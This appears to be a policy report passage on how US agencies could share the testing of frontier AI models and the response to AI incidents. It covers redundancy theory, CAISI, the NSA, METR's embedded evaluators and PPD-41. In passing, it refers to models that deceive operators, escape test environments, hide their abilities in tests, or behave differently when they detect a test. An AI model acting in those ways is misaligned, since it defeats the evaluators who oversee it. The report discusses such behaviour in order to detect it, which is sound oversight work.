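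The classic defence of overlap is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau. It begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought governments needed similar backups. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

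A second agency is most useful when it uses different methods from the first, because two agencies that run the same tests on the same information will make highly correlated mistakes. Suppose that each agency misses one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same model only once in a hundred times. If their mistakes are correlated, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each agency's miss rate and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to 5.5 percent, and half the benefit of adding the second agency is lost.

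Jonathan Bendor examined Landau's idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985), using case studies of public transport in American cities. He found that rivalry between agencies could improve planning, since each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's proposals. This benefit depends on the agencies having different goals, because two friendly agencies with the same outlook might never look for those weaknesses.

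Overlap can also make each agency less careful. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, used game theory to model a political leader choosing how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose how hard to work and may disagree with the leader about policy. Overlap can help the leader when no agency shares the leader's aims, but it helps less if even one agency roughly does. Several agencies may do worse than one, because each can save effort by relying on the others. In the example above, two agencies whose mistakes are independent do better than a single careful one only if each misses less than about 32 percent of dangerous models. If each misses 35 percent, both will miss the same model about 12 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the single agency. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had a similar problem before the attempted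 bombing of Flight 253.

Ting adds that a leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need a second agency. Taking it away is easier for a president who assigned the task by executive order than for one who would have to ask Congress.

By the same arithmetic, developers will have more safe models wrongly blocked if either agency can stop a release. If each agency wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block 19 percent of safe models. It is therefore easier to justify having both agencies test models than giving each of them a veto.

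In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) think the word "redundancy" covers too many different situations. The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, but they have different remedies and expertise. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety, and most have their own products or tasks, but no one is responsible for the whole system. A power line across federal land may need approval from several agencies, any of which can block it. Merging agencies might help in some of these cases, but Freeman and Rossi generally prefer to make the agencies coordinate.

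They describe tools that vary a good deal in strength. The weakest is a duty to consult another agency, because the deciding agency can hear the advice and then ignore it. A duty to respond publicly to the advice makes it harder to ignore. Congress can go further by requiring the deciding agency to follow the advice or justify departing from it, or by requiring the other agency's consent. Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what, or write rules jointly, as the environmental and road safety agencies did for cars. The President can impose coordination through White House offices and task forces.

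Whether agencies share a power is a separate question from whether they coordinate. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn that reformers who confuse the two can do damage. If two agencies give contradictory instructions because they don't coordinate, taking the power away from one of them ends the contradiction but also removes the second check.

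### Splitting a regulator with two missions

Sometimes one agency has too many jobs. Biber (2012), in a reply to Freeman and Rossi, expects the choice between combining decisions and dividing them always to remain. The usual argument for division is that an agency cannot both promote and police an industry, but American experience only partly supports this.

In 1954 Congress directed the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics came to believe that the commission favored promotion over safety. A 1974 law abolished it and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. The old commission's research and weapons work went to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

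Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's inquiry into the accident found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Much of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission and brought their habits with them. The case shows that a new legal mission doesn't quickly change how people work, though one accident cannot show whether a combined agency would have done worse.

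Decades later, critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator responsible only for safety had little reason to care about the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit those benefits. Giving safety to a separate regulator removes the bias toward promotion, but it may make the regulator too cautious.

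The second case is offshore oil. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting an enormous oil spill. On 19 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The revenue office separated that October, and the other two in October 2011, more than sixteen months after the order. GAO reported in 2016 that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

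Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) is the most direct study of regulators with competing mandates. Carrigan used the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes under President George W. Bush to compare agencies that combined regulation with other work against agencies that did not. Agencies with combined roles tended to score worse. This comparison is better evidence than a single disaster, but the ratings measured planning and management as well as results, and Congress may give such agencies harder jobs.

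Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service and doubted the popular explanation that it failed because collecting revenue had compromised its safety oversight. Its revenue staff and offshore safety staff already worked in separate units, so the goal of raising money could have had little effect on inspections. Carrigan found that the service had responded to politicians of both parties and much of the public, who wanted more drilling. If Carrigan is right, breaking up the service addressed a conflict that was not the main cause of its failure, and made it harder to coordinate leasing and safety.

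Before splitting an agency, a reformer should find out whether the same manager trades one mission against the other. If so, a separate chain of command inside the department may be enough. The argument for full separation is stronger when one office brings a case and another judges it. Freeman and Rossi cite workplace safety, where one agency sets standards and inspects employers while an independent commission hears disputes. A future AI regulator could use the same design for contested penalties.

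### What reorganising costs in money and time

Britain reorganises its government far more often than the United States does, so most of the useful figures are British. *Reorganising central government* (2010), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted more than 90 reorganisations between May 2005 and June 2009. It surveyed 51 of them and estimated that they cost £780 million, or about £15 million each. Around 85 percent of this was spent on public bodies at arm's length from ministers, which are more like an AI testing centre than whole departments are. The estimate leaves out many indirect costs. It also leaves out any savings, because the auditors found little evidence of measurable benefits, and no department had set measures that could have shown them.

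*Creating and dismantling government departments*, by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimates that the cost of a new department starts at £15 million, with up to £34 million more in lost productivity. The second figure assumes that a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months, which is meant to be a cautious assumption. That loss equals about 3.3 percent of a year's payroll, so a testing body of 300 people would lose the equivalent of ten people for a year.

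Equalising salaries can cost more than the rest of a merger combined. When Britain created its Department for Work and Pensions in 2001, it accounted for £140 million of an estimated £173 million. Congress would face the same problem if it merged AI specialists on special salaries with civil servants on ordinary pay.

The best record of how long a merger takes comes from Britain's foreign and aid ministries. The Prime Minister announced their merger on 16 June 2020, and the new department opened on 2 September. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of FCO and DFID* (2024), managers first planned 59 pieces of work, found this unrealistic, and cut the plan to seven core programmes, such as a single personnel and finance system. They finished those in April 2023, 31 months after the department opened. By then, seven people had served as transformation director. The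 merger cost at least £24.7 million, and the department rated its loss of aid expertise as a "severe" risk.

The auditors also found benefits, including a better joint response to Ebola in Uganda. The pandemic, cuts to the aid budget and the war in Ukraine would have slowed any reorganisation in those years, but a wait of this length is not unusual. For *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, White and Dunleavy interviewed senior officials about thirty years of mergers and break-ups. They advised governments to expect at least two years before concrete benefits.

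AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, roughly three months apart. At that pace, one company would release about eight major models during a two-year transition, and about ten during a transition as long as the British merger. Other developers would release models in the same period.

Most staff would keep working during that time, so oversight would not stop. But averages can mislead for a small technical body, where a few experts may do work that nobody else understands. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* reports that turnover nearly doubled in one senior grade after the merger of the foreign and aid ministries. If turnover rose that much among the people who design tests for dangerous capabilities, the testing body could keep most of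 its staff and still be unable to judge a new model.

Britain created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, and on 22 July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that other departments would take over its work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, moved to the Cabinet Office at the centre of government. The business department took over responsibility for AI investment and infrastructure. Seven weeks after the announcement, ministers admitted that some policy areas had not been assigned to a department and some staff did not know where they would work, as Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026).

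Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that the old department had only just recovered from its own creation. But he concedes that the department struggled at first to influence the rest of government, so a place near the Prime Minister may help the institute. It is too early to say whether that benefit will outweigh the disruption of another reorganisation. At least the institute moved as a unit, which should protect its testing teams better than splitting it up would have.

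Careful preparation can reduce these costs. Before the Department for Work and Pensions opened, a committee compared the options and ran local trials. The Institute for Government judged that the merger had held up over time, even though Tony Blair chose the opposite of what the committee recommended. In 2010, the National Audit Office proposed a similarly cautious approach for all departments. Most staff would stay where they were for two years while reporting lines changed, and the government would decide only afterwards whether to move them.

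### Statute or executive order

A British prime minister can create a department in about a day. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government explained in Government News' *UK report warns against rushed restructures* that Parliament's approval can follow months later and is automatic unless a member objects. Half of the major changes between 1979 and 2009 had less than four days of preparation, according to The Independent. The next prime minister can undo such changes quickly too. By 2010, 13 of the 25 departments Britain had created since 1980 no longer existed. The United States had created two in the same period and still had both.

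American presidents normally need a statute to move an agency from one department to another, because their special authority to reorganise agencies lapsed in 1984. President Obama asked Congress for a new version of that authority in 2012. A Secretary often has more freedom to reorganise within a department, which is how Salazar could break up the oil regulator without waiting for Congress.

An executive order is a much faster way to coordinate existing agencies than legislation. Executive Order 14409 gave three departments two months to build its framework, while Goldwater-Nichols took more than four and a half years from General Jones's testimony to Reagan's signature. Congress can act within months after a disaster, but then it has less time to check the design.

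A new president can also easily revoke an executive order, as happened to President Biden's order on AI after less than fifteen months. A statute survives a change of president, though Congress can still underfund it or repeal parts of it.

The President can tell an agency to do new work but needs Congress to fund any work that existing budgets can't cover. This limit matters more for AI testing than for a committee that only meets, because testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

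Executive orders and statutes differ most in how far they can bind companies. An executive order can oblige a private developer to act only if Congress has already given the President a suitable power, as Biden claimed it had in the Defense Production Act. An order can also set conditions for companies that want government contracts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, concluded that Executive Order 14409 created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Only a statute can impose a general duty on developers and set a penalty for breaking it.

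Mistakes in a statute are hard to correct. A definition of a dangerous model, for example, could be out of date before Congress returned to it. Shah (2019) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that statutory coordination rules can also make it unclear who is accountable and insulate agencies from the President. A sensible statute would set duties and penalties, name the responsible official, and leave test thresholds to rules that the official can revise.

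### Why Congress rarely chooses the best design

This advice assumes that Congress wants the design that works best, but the political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Flawed by Design* (1999) that it usually doesn't. Zegart studied the origins of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. Existing departments had much to lose from strong new bodies and fought to keep them weak, while few members of Congress could win votes by opposing the departments. The Navy, for example, helped ensure that the Joint Chiefs would have little power over it.

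Freeman and Rossi describe related pressures in domestic policy. Committees want a share of any new power for the agencies they oversee. Members can claim credit when shared programmes succeed and blame another committee's agency when they fail. Dividing authority between two agencies may also be the only compromise available. If some lawmakers think the environmental agency alone would set car standards too strictly, and others think the transport agency alone would set them too loosely, giving both a role may produce a result everyone can accept. The average American law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

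*How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* (Foarta, 2022) presents a theoretical case that overlapping agencies can help voters hold politicians to account, so an untidy arrangement is not always a mistake.

Zegart's argument still holds as a prediction that good designs will be late and rare, even though Congress passed Goldwater-Nichols over the Pentagon's resistance. By then the weak Joint Chiefs of 1947 had lasted for almost forty years, and the reformers had needed both military failures and powerful sponsors in Congress. For AI oversight, the argument favours giving new powers to an existing agency over merging several, because a merger would take something away from more congressional committees.

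### Starting from the defect

It is safer to start with the defect in oversight and look for the smallest change that would fix it, because a reformer who starts with a favourite structure will find reasons to use it.

| Defect | How to recognise it | Usual remedy | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No agency has a power that someone needs | New legal power for the agency with the most relevant staff | A council, which cannot use a power none of its members has |
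| Harmful overlap | Contradictory orders, or each agency waits for another | Lead agency, or a written agreement on who acts | Abolishing one agency's role and losing its check |
| Conflict of mission | The same manager gains in one job by neglecting another | Separate decision-makers, inside the department if possible | More money for the same manager |
| Lack of skill | The agency has the power but cannot judge the evidence | Budget, hiring and staff on loan | Almost any reorganisation |

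The first step is to address gaps in legal power and lack of skill, since reorganizing offices fixes neither. If several agencies have the power and the skill but their work conflicts, the next step is to name a lead agency. A council makes sense when no agency could lead without deciding matters that belong to the others. Congress should consider a merger only if a lead agency has repeatedly failed to get the help it needs from other agencies, or if the work plainly requires a single budget. The last steps are to choose between an executive order and a statute, and to write down in advance what would count as failure and when someone will check for it.

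For example, Executive Order 14409 does not say which office tells a developer whether a new model is a covered frontier model. The Treasury might refer the question to the NSA while the NSA waits for a formal request from the Treasury.

The government already has the power to answer a developer's questions, because answering puts no duty on the developer. The NSA also has the relevant skill. But three departments share the framework and none of them has to reply, so the President should make the NSA the lead agency and give it a deadline for replying, perhaps ten working days.

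The NSA's missions may also conflict, because it might want a capable hacking model, or the software flaws the model finds, for its own spying. CISA does not spy, so it should see the test results and be able to attach a written dissent, as a service chief can under Goldwater-Nichols. Someone outside both agencies should settle disagreements. The National Cyber Director would be the natural choice, but Jay Clayton, who is doing that job for now, also coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Until the Senate confirms a permanent cyber director, the White House chief of staff would be a more neutral judge.

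The President could make all these changes by amending the order, without moving anyone or waiting for Congress. After six months, officials could count how many answers were late and how often CISA dissented. Late answers would suggest that the NSA needs more staff or a stronger incentive to reply. Repeated dissents that nobody answered would be a reason to move the decision elsewhere. The amended order would still not require developers to ask the question, and only Congress could make them ask if those with capable models stopped doing so.

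## Assigning the testing of models

A deadline for the NSA would get developers an answer about hacking, the only danger used to define a covered frontier model. Someone also has to test whether a new model could help design a weapon or whether it deceives its operators. No American body has everything it would need to run all of these tests. It would probably work best to leave each test to the specialists who understand the danger and make one official responsible for the whole assessment.

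### What a tester needs

Testers need access to a model before its release, early enough for the developer to act on a bad result. They should also get a version without safeguards, because they learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. To look for deception, they need the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers sometimes agree to all this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning.

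A thorough test also takes a lot of computing power. Developers can lend it for ordinary tests, but tests built on military secrets must run on machines cleared for classified work, which are scarce. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Central Command acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work in 2025. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much capacity on classified networks. Companies were then building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chip. The NSA may well have more computing power for classified work than outsiders know.

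Staff need security clearances for classified tests and expertise in the subject they are testing. Skill at hacking, for example, does not qualify someone to judge whether a recipe for a pathogen would work. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate aide similarly said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside evaluators might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

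Finally, testers must be free to report bad news. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Government testers are less likely to have such ties, but their superiors may have political reasons to withhold a result.

| Candidate | Access before release | Computing and clearances | Strongest subject | Freedom to report |
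|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Leads unclassified tests; small budget | Some skill in several subjects | Publication reportedly stopped in 2026 |
| NSA | Voluntary, under the order | Cleared staff and secure machines | Hacking | Mostly inside government |
| Energy laboratories | By agreement | Cleared staff and secure machines | Nuclear weapons, some biology | Mostly inside government |
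| Independent evaluators | By invitation, sometimes very deep | Usually the developer's machines | Deception and escape | Publish, but the developer can redact |

Department of Energy laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design America's nuclear weapons. Much of what they know is secret, and a tester who lacks that knowledge can't tell whether a model's answer is right. These laboratories should therefore run the nuclear weapons tests of AI models under almost any arrangement. It is less clear who should run the biology tests, because scientists publish most of the relevant research, so civilian testers can do a good deal without secret information.

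### CAISI's three names

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That was fair with respect to testing, since the centre kept its voluntary agreements and continued to evaluate models. But Lutnick also asked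 it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The White House's AI Action Plan then gave it about fifteen more tasks, including checking Chinese models for political bias and helping to organise a hackathon.

After President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, the centre was renamed CAISSI. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still uses the name CAISI for some of its work. According to the page, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The page does not mention deception or loss of control.

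The centre has never had enough money for its tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, gives its budget as $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million, and the America First Policy Institute counts $30 million in total since 2024. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because $30 million over two or three years is $10 million to $15 million a year.

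The America First Policy Institute estimates that the centre has 20 to 30 staff. If 25 people each cost $250,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, a $10 million budget leaves less than $4 million for computing and everything else. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told him in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), but did not go as far as agreeing to a tenfold increase.

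The centre has also had a chaotic year. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

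On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the administration to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The halt may not have been complete, since NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first press report of the order.

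### Testing an industry while promoting it

One objection to CAISI's mission is that a body which promotes an industry should not judge its products. The previous cases suggest that the test is whether the same manager gains in one job by neglecting the other. That is true at CAISI, at least on paper, where one director runs a staff small enough to fit in a classroom. Because its agreements are voluntary, the centre could lose access to a developer's next model after a harsh report. Such a report could also help foreign governments justify the rules that the centre is supposed to oppose.

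The centre's publications are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Budd's letter praises its reports on weaknesses in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A body that promotes American AI can easily criticise a foreign rival. But the centre may simply have tested these models because anyone can download and test them without the developer's agreement.

The events of 2026 point more towards political control than towards capture by industry. The reported order to stop publishing came from the government, while OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may support a tester because it is competent or because it is harmless, so that support is weak evidence either way. Some critics told the Associated Press that closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expected it to bring prominence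 and perhaps more money, and both could easily be right. The order to stop publishing may also have had a sound reason, because a detailed report on how well a model can hack is useful to criminals.

CAISI is too small to justify a full split like that of the Atomic Energy Commission. Lutnick could instead give the work on foreign regulation to the part of his department that promotes exports, leaving CAISI's director to answer only for tests and standards. That would not protect the centre from the White House. To do that, Congress could require the director to send every assessment of an American frontier model to a few of its committees within a fixed number of days. The director could send them in confidence if necessary, so officials could still keep a result from the public but not from those committees.

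### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 and has no regulatory powers. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and developers let it test their models voluntarily. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The British institute still publishes findings about leading American models.

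CAISI and the British institute have about equal legal powers, but CAISI has much less money. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The America First Policy Institute compares total commitments and finds over $330 million for the British institute and $30 million for CAISI, which it argues has the larger mandate. Britain's example suggests that a testing body can do serious work without the power to punish, provided it has money, specialists and permission to publish.

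The comparison has limits. Most of the leading developers are American, so a British minister has less reason to protect them from an embarrassing result. It is also too early to know how independent the institute will be in the Cabinet Office. The institute cannot replace American testers in assessing nuclear weapons risks from models, because the United States guards its weapon design secrets even from allies. When the institute finds something alarming, it can only tell the developer, the government and the public.

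### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a team from METR the same kind of access as its employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team uses company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

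Testers with such access can find problems that outside testers would miss. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers who receive only a finished model would not see those systems.

Limits on publication can keep important evidence from readers. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, but it can require redactions. OpenAI can also redact confidential information, and can ask for a delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,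 on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal, and did so. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR itself found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give the full version even to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science. In a letter the same day, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but not from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since its rivals would learn from the evidence, but it doesn't explain why officials who can keep secrets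 shouldn't see that evidence.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to their models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that dislikes a report can refuse access the next time. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality within METR. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. This protects the companies, but a researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour in one model may be unable to warn a colleague who is testing another.

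Independent evaluators are therefore useful as specialists, but they are a poor substitute for a government tester. They would be more useful if the developer had to let them give an unredacted report to one official with a security clearance. That official could ask another team to repeat the important tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

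### One commander and several specialists

Congress or the President could set up a single body to test models for every risk. A developer would then negotiate once and hand over its model once. A single team might also notice connections between results, such as when a model seems weak at biology but hid its abilities in another test. But that team would need the nuclear laboratories' secrets, the NSA's hackers and people who study deception, and it could recruit quickly only by taking people from the places where they work now. Any blind spot in its methods would also affect every test.

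Testing could also be organised like the combatant commands, where specialists supply the forces and one commander is responsible for the mission. The NSA would supply a team to test models for hacking, the energy laboratories would supply one for nuclear and some biological risks, and an independent evaluator would supply one for deception and escape. Each organisation would keep its staff, methods and secrets. A coordinator would combine the teams' work and sign the assessment.

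CAISI's director is the natural coordinator. The centre already has agreements with developers, and it is the only one of the candidates whose job spans several kinds of risk. NIST's page also tells it to coordinate evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. But a small civilian office cannot expect the NSA to obey it out of politeness. An executive order should therefore list the coordinator's powers one by one, as Goldwater-Nichols did for commanders. The coordinator would:

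- choose the version of the model that everyone tests, and set the schedule;
- reject a team leader whom an agency proposes;
- receive all results in full, including the classified ones;
- send back incomplete work, and tell the White House when an agency fails to deliver.

The NSA would still tell developers whether a model counts as covered. It could also serve as coordinator. It has far more money and influence than CAISI, but it knows less about biology and deception, and its spying gives it a conflict of interest.

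The choice of CAISI depends on conditions it does not meet today: a permanent director, some cleared staff and a secure place to read the NSA's results. The head of NIST already runs a large agency and would have little time to direct CAISI as well. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would help, according to Congress.wiki's summary, by giving the centre a basis in law and setting up a testing programme across agencies, although participation would remain mostly voluntary.

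The administration may already have chosen a different arrangement. It finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the framework names a coordinator, developers may know who it is, but outsiders cannot hold that person to account while the framework is unpublished.

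### Three tests in thirty days

The best practical argument for a coordinator is that testing time is limited. Suppose a developer grants the full 30 days of the voluntary window, and the tests for hacking, weapons and escape take 15 days each. If the agencies test one after another, the work takes 45 days, and the third test begins the day after the window closes.

| Days | Tests in sequence | Tests in parallel |
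|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Hacking | Hacking, weapons and escape |
| 16–30 | Weapons | Comparing results, repeating doubtful tests, hearing the developer, writing the assessment |
| 31–45 | Escape, after the window has closed | None |

Running the tests in parallel takes no more work in total, but the three teams must be able to use the model at the same time, under one agreement with the developer. They also need the same version, because their results would not be comparable if the developer improved the model in the second week. Peak demand for computing power would be about three times as high, which is a problem mainly for the classified tests.

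When teams test a model in parallel, one team's discovery comes too late to shape another team's plan. The coordinator could reduce this problem with a short daily exchange. For example, the NSA might report that the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, without revealing how the test works.

METR worked at close to this pace when it assessed the risk from AI agents at four developers between 16 February and 16 March 2026. But it covered only one type of risk, and those dates probably leave out much of the preparation and writing, so a full government assessment might not fit in the 30 days, which are also a maximum. If a developer offered only ten, even the parallel schedule would be too long, and the coordinator would have to say in the assessment which tests were missing.

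### Settling conflicting findings

Competent testers can disagree even when they have seen much the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Further testing might not settle such a dispute, because it is partly about how to interpret the threshold.

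The coordinator should resolve conflicts over what the government concludes, using a rule set before the results arrive. That rule should treat positive and negative findings differently. A team that gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that the model can do it, but when a team fails, either the model lacks the ability or the team may have prompted it poorly. A dangerous finding should therefore stand until someone shows a flaw in the test. It should lead to a repeat test, not automatically to a ban, because otherwise false alarms would multiply with every team added.

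Suppose on day 15 an energy laboratory reports that a model gave real help with a pathogen, and SecureBio, testing the same version, reports that it did not. The coordinator has the two teams exchange methods, as far as secrecy rules allow, and repeat the disputed part of the testing by day 22. If they still disagree, the coordinator decides by day 25 and attaches the losing side's dissent. The developer can reply in writing but has no vote.

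An agency that rejects the decision could appeal to the White House chief of staff. The appeal should end by day 28. If it does not, the coordinator's finding stands, so that an agency cannot win by waiting for the window to close.

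## Assigning the response to incidents

Testers will miss some dangers, and others will appear only after release, when criminals combine a model with tools its developer never saw. Officials then have hours to act, rather than the thirty days of a pre-release review. They also have to work with people testers rarely meet, such as the victim's engineers and the police. No single agency does all of this well, so each step of the response needs an agency responsible for it, and one coordinator has to manage the handovers.

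| Step | Task | Natural owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Take the first call and record the facts | One desk at CISA, open at all hours | A victim should need only one number |
| Triage | Judge how serious it is and what kind of danger it poses | The coordinator | Someone must see all the reports together |
| Contain | Cut off the intruder and repair the damage | Victim and developer, with CISA's help | They control the machines |
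| Investigate | Identify the attacker; explain the model's behaviour | FBI for the attacker, CAISI for the model | The two tasks need different skills |
| Warn others | Publish the signs of an attack | CISA | It has little reason to keep them secret |
| Learn | Find the causes and recommend changes | An independent board | Responders are poor judges of their own work |

The owners will sometimes want opposite things. The FBI may want to watch an intruder for a few hours to find out who it is, while the engineers at a hospital want the intruder gone. The coordinator needs the authority to choose between them and a list of who has accepted which task, but doesn't need to know more about hacking than either of them.

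### The 2016 directive on cyber incidents

The closest American model is Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* reports that Lisa Monaco, his homeland security adviser, said the directive would help answer a question she heard too often after cyberattacks: "who do I call for help?"

Obama divided the federal response to cyber incidents into three concurrent lines of effort. The FBI leads the investigation of the attacker, collecting evidence and finding other victims. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the work on the victim's systems. Its staff give technical help and try to limit the damage, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence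 leads intelligence support. The department responsible for the affected industry also takes part, such as the Department of Energy after an attack on a power company.

For a significant incident, these agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include private companies. The White House can order the group's formation, or two agencies can request it. Obama also told whichever agency first hears of an incident to notify the others quickly, so a victim's report should reach the right agency even if the victim calls a different one. Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent rule for frontier models.

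The group coordinates the agencies' work, but each agency keeps control of its own people unless the agencies agree otherwise. The group's head therefore has much less authority than a combatant commander. If the FBI and CISA disagree, they have to take the dispute to the White House.

The SolarWinds breach was the group's first big test under public scrutiny. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies used it to break into far fewer of them, including nine federal agencies. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation in December while investigating a breach of its own systems. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian agencies to act, and three days later the National Security Council activated a coordination group, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant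 Federal and Private Sector Response*. A second group handled attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021.

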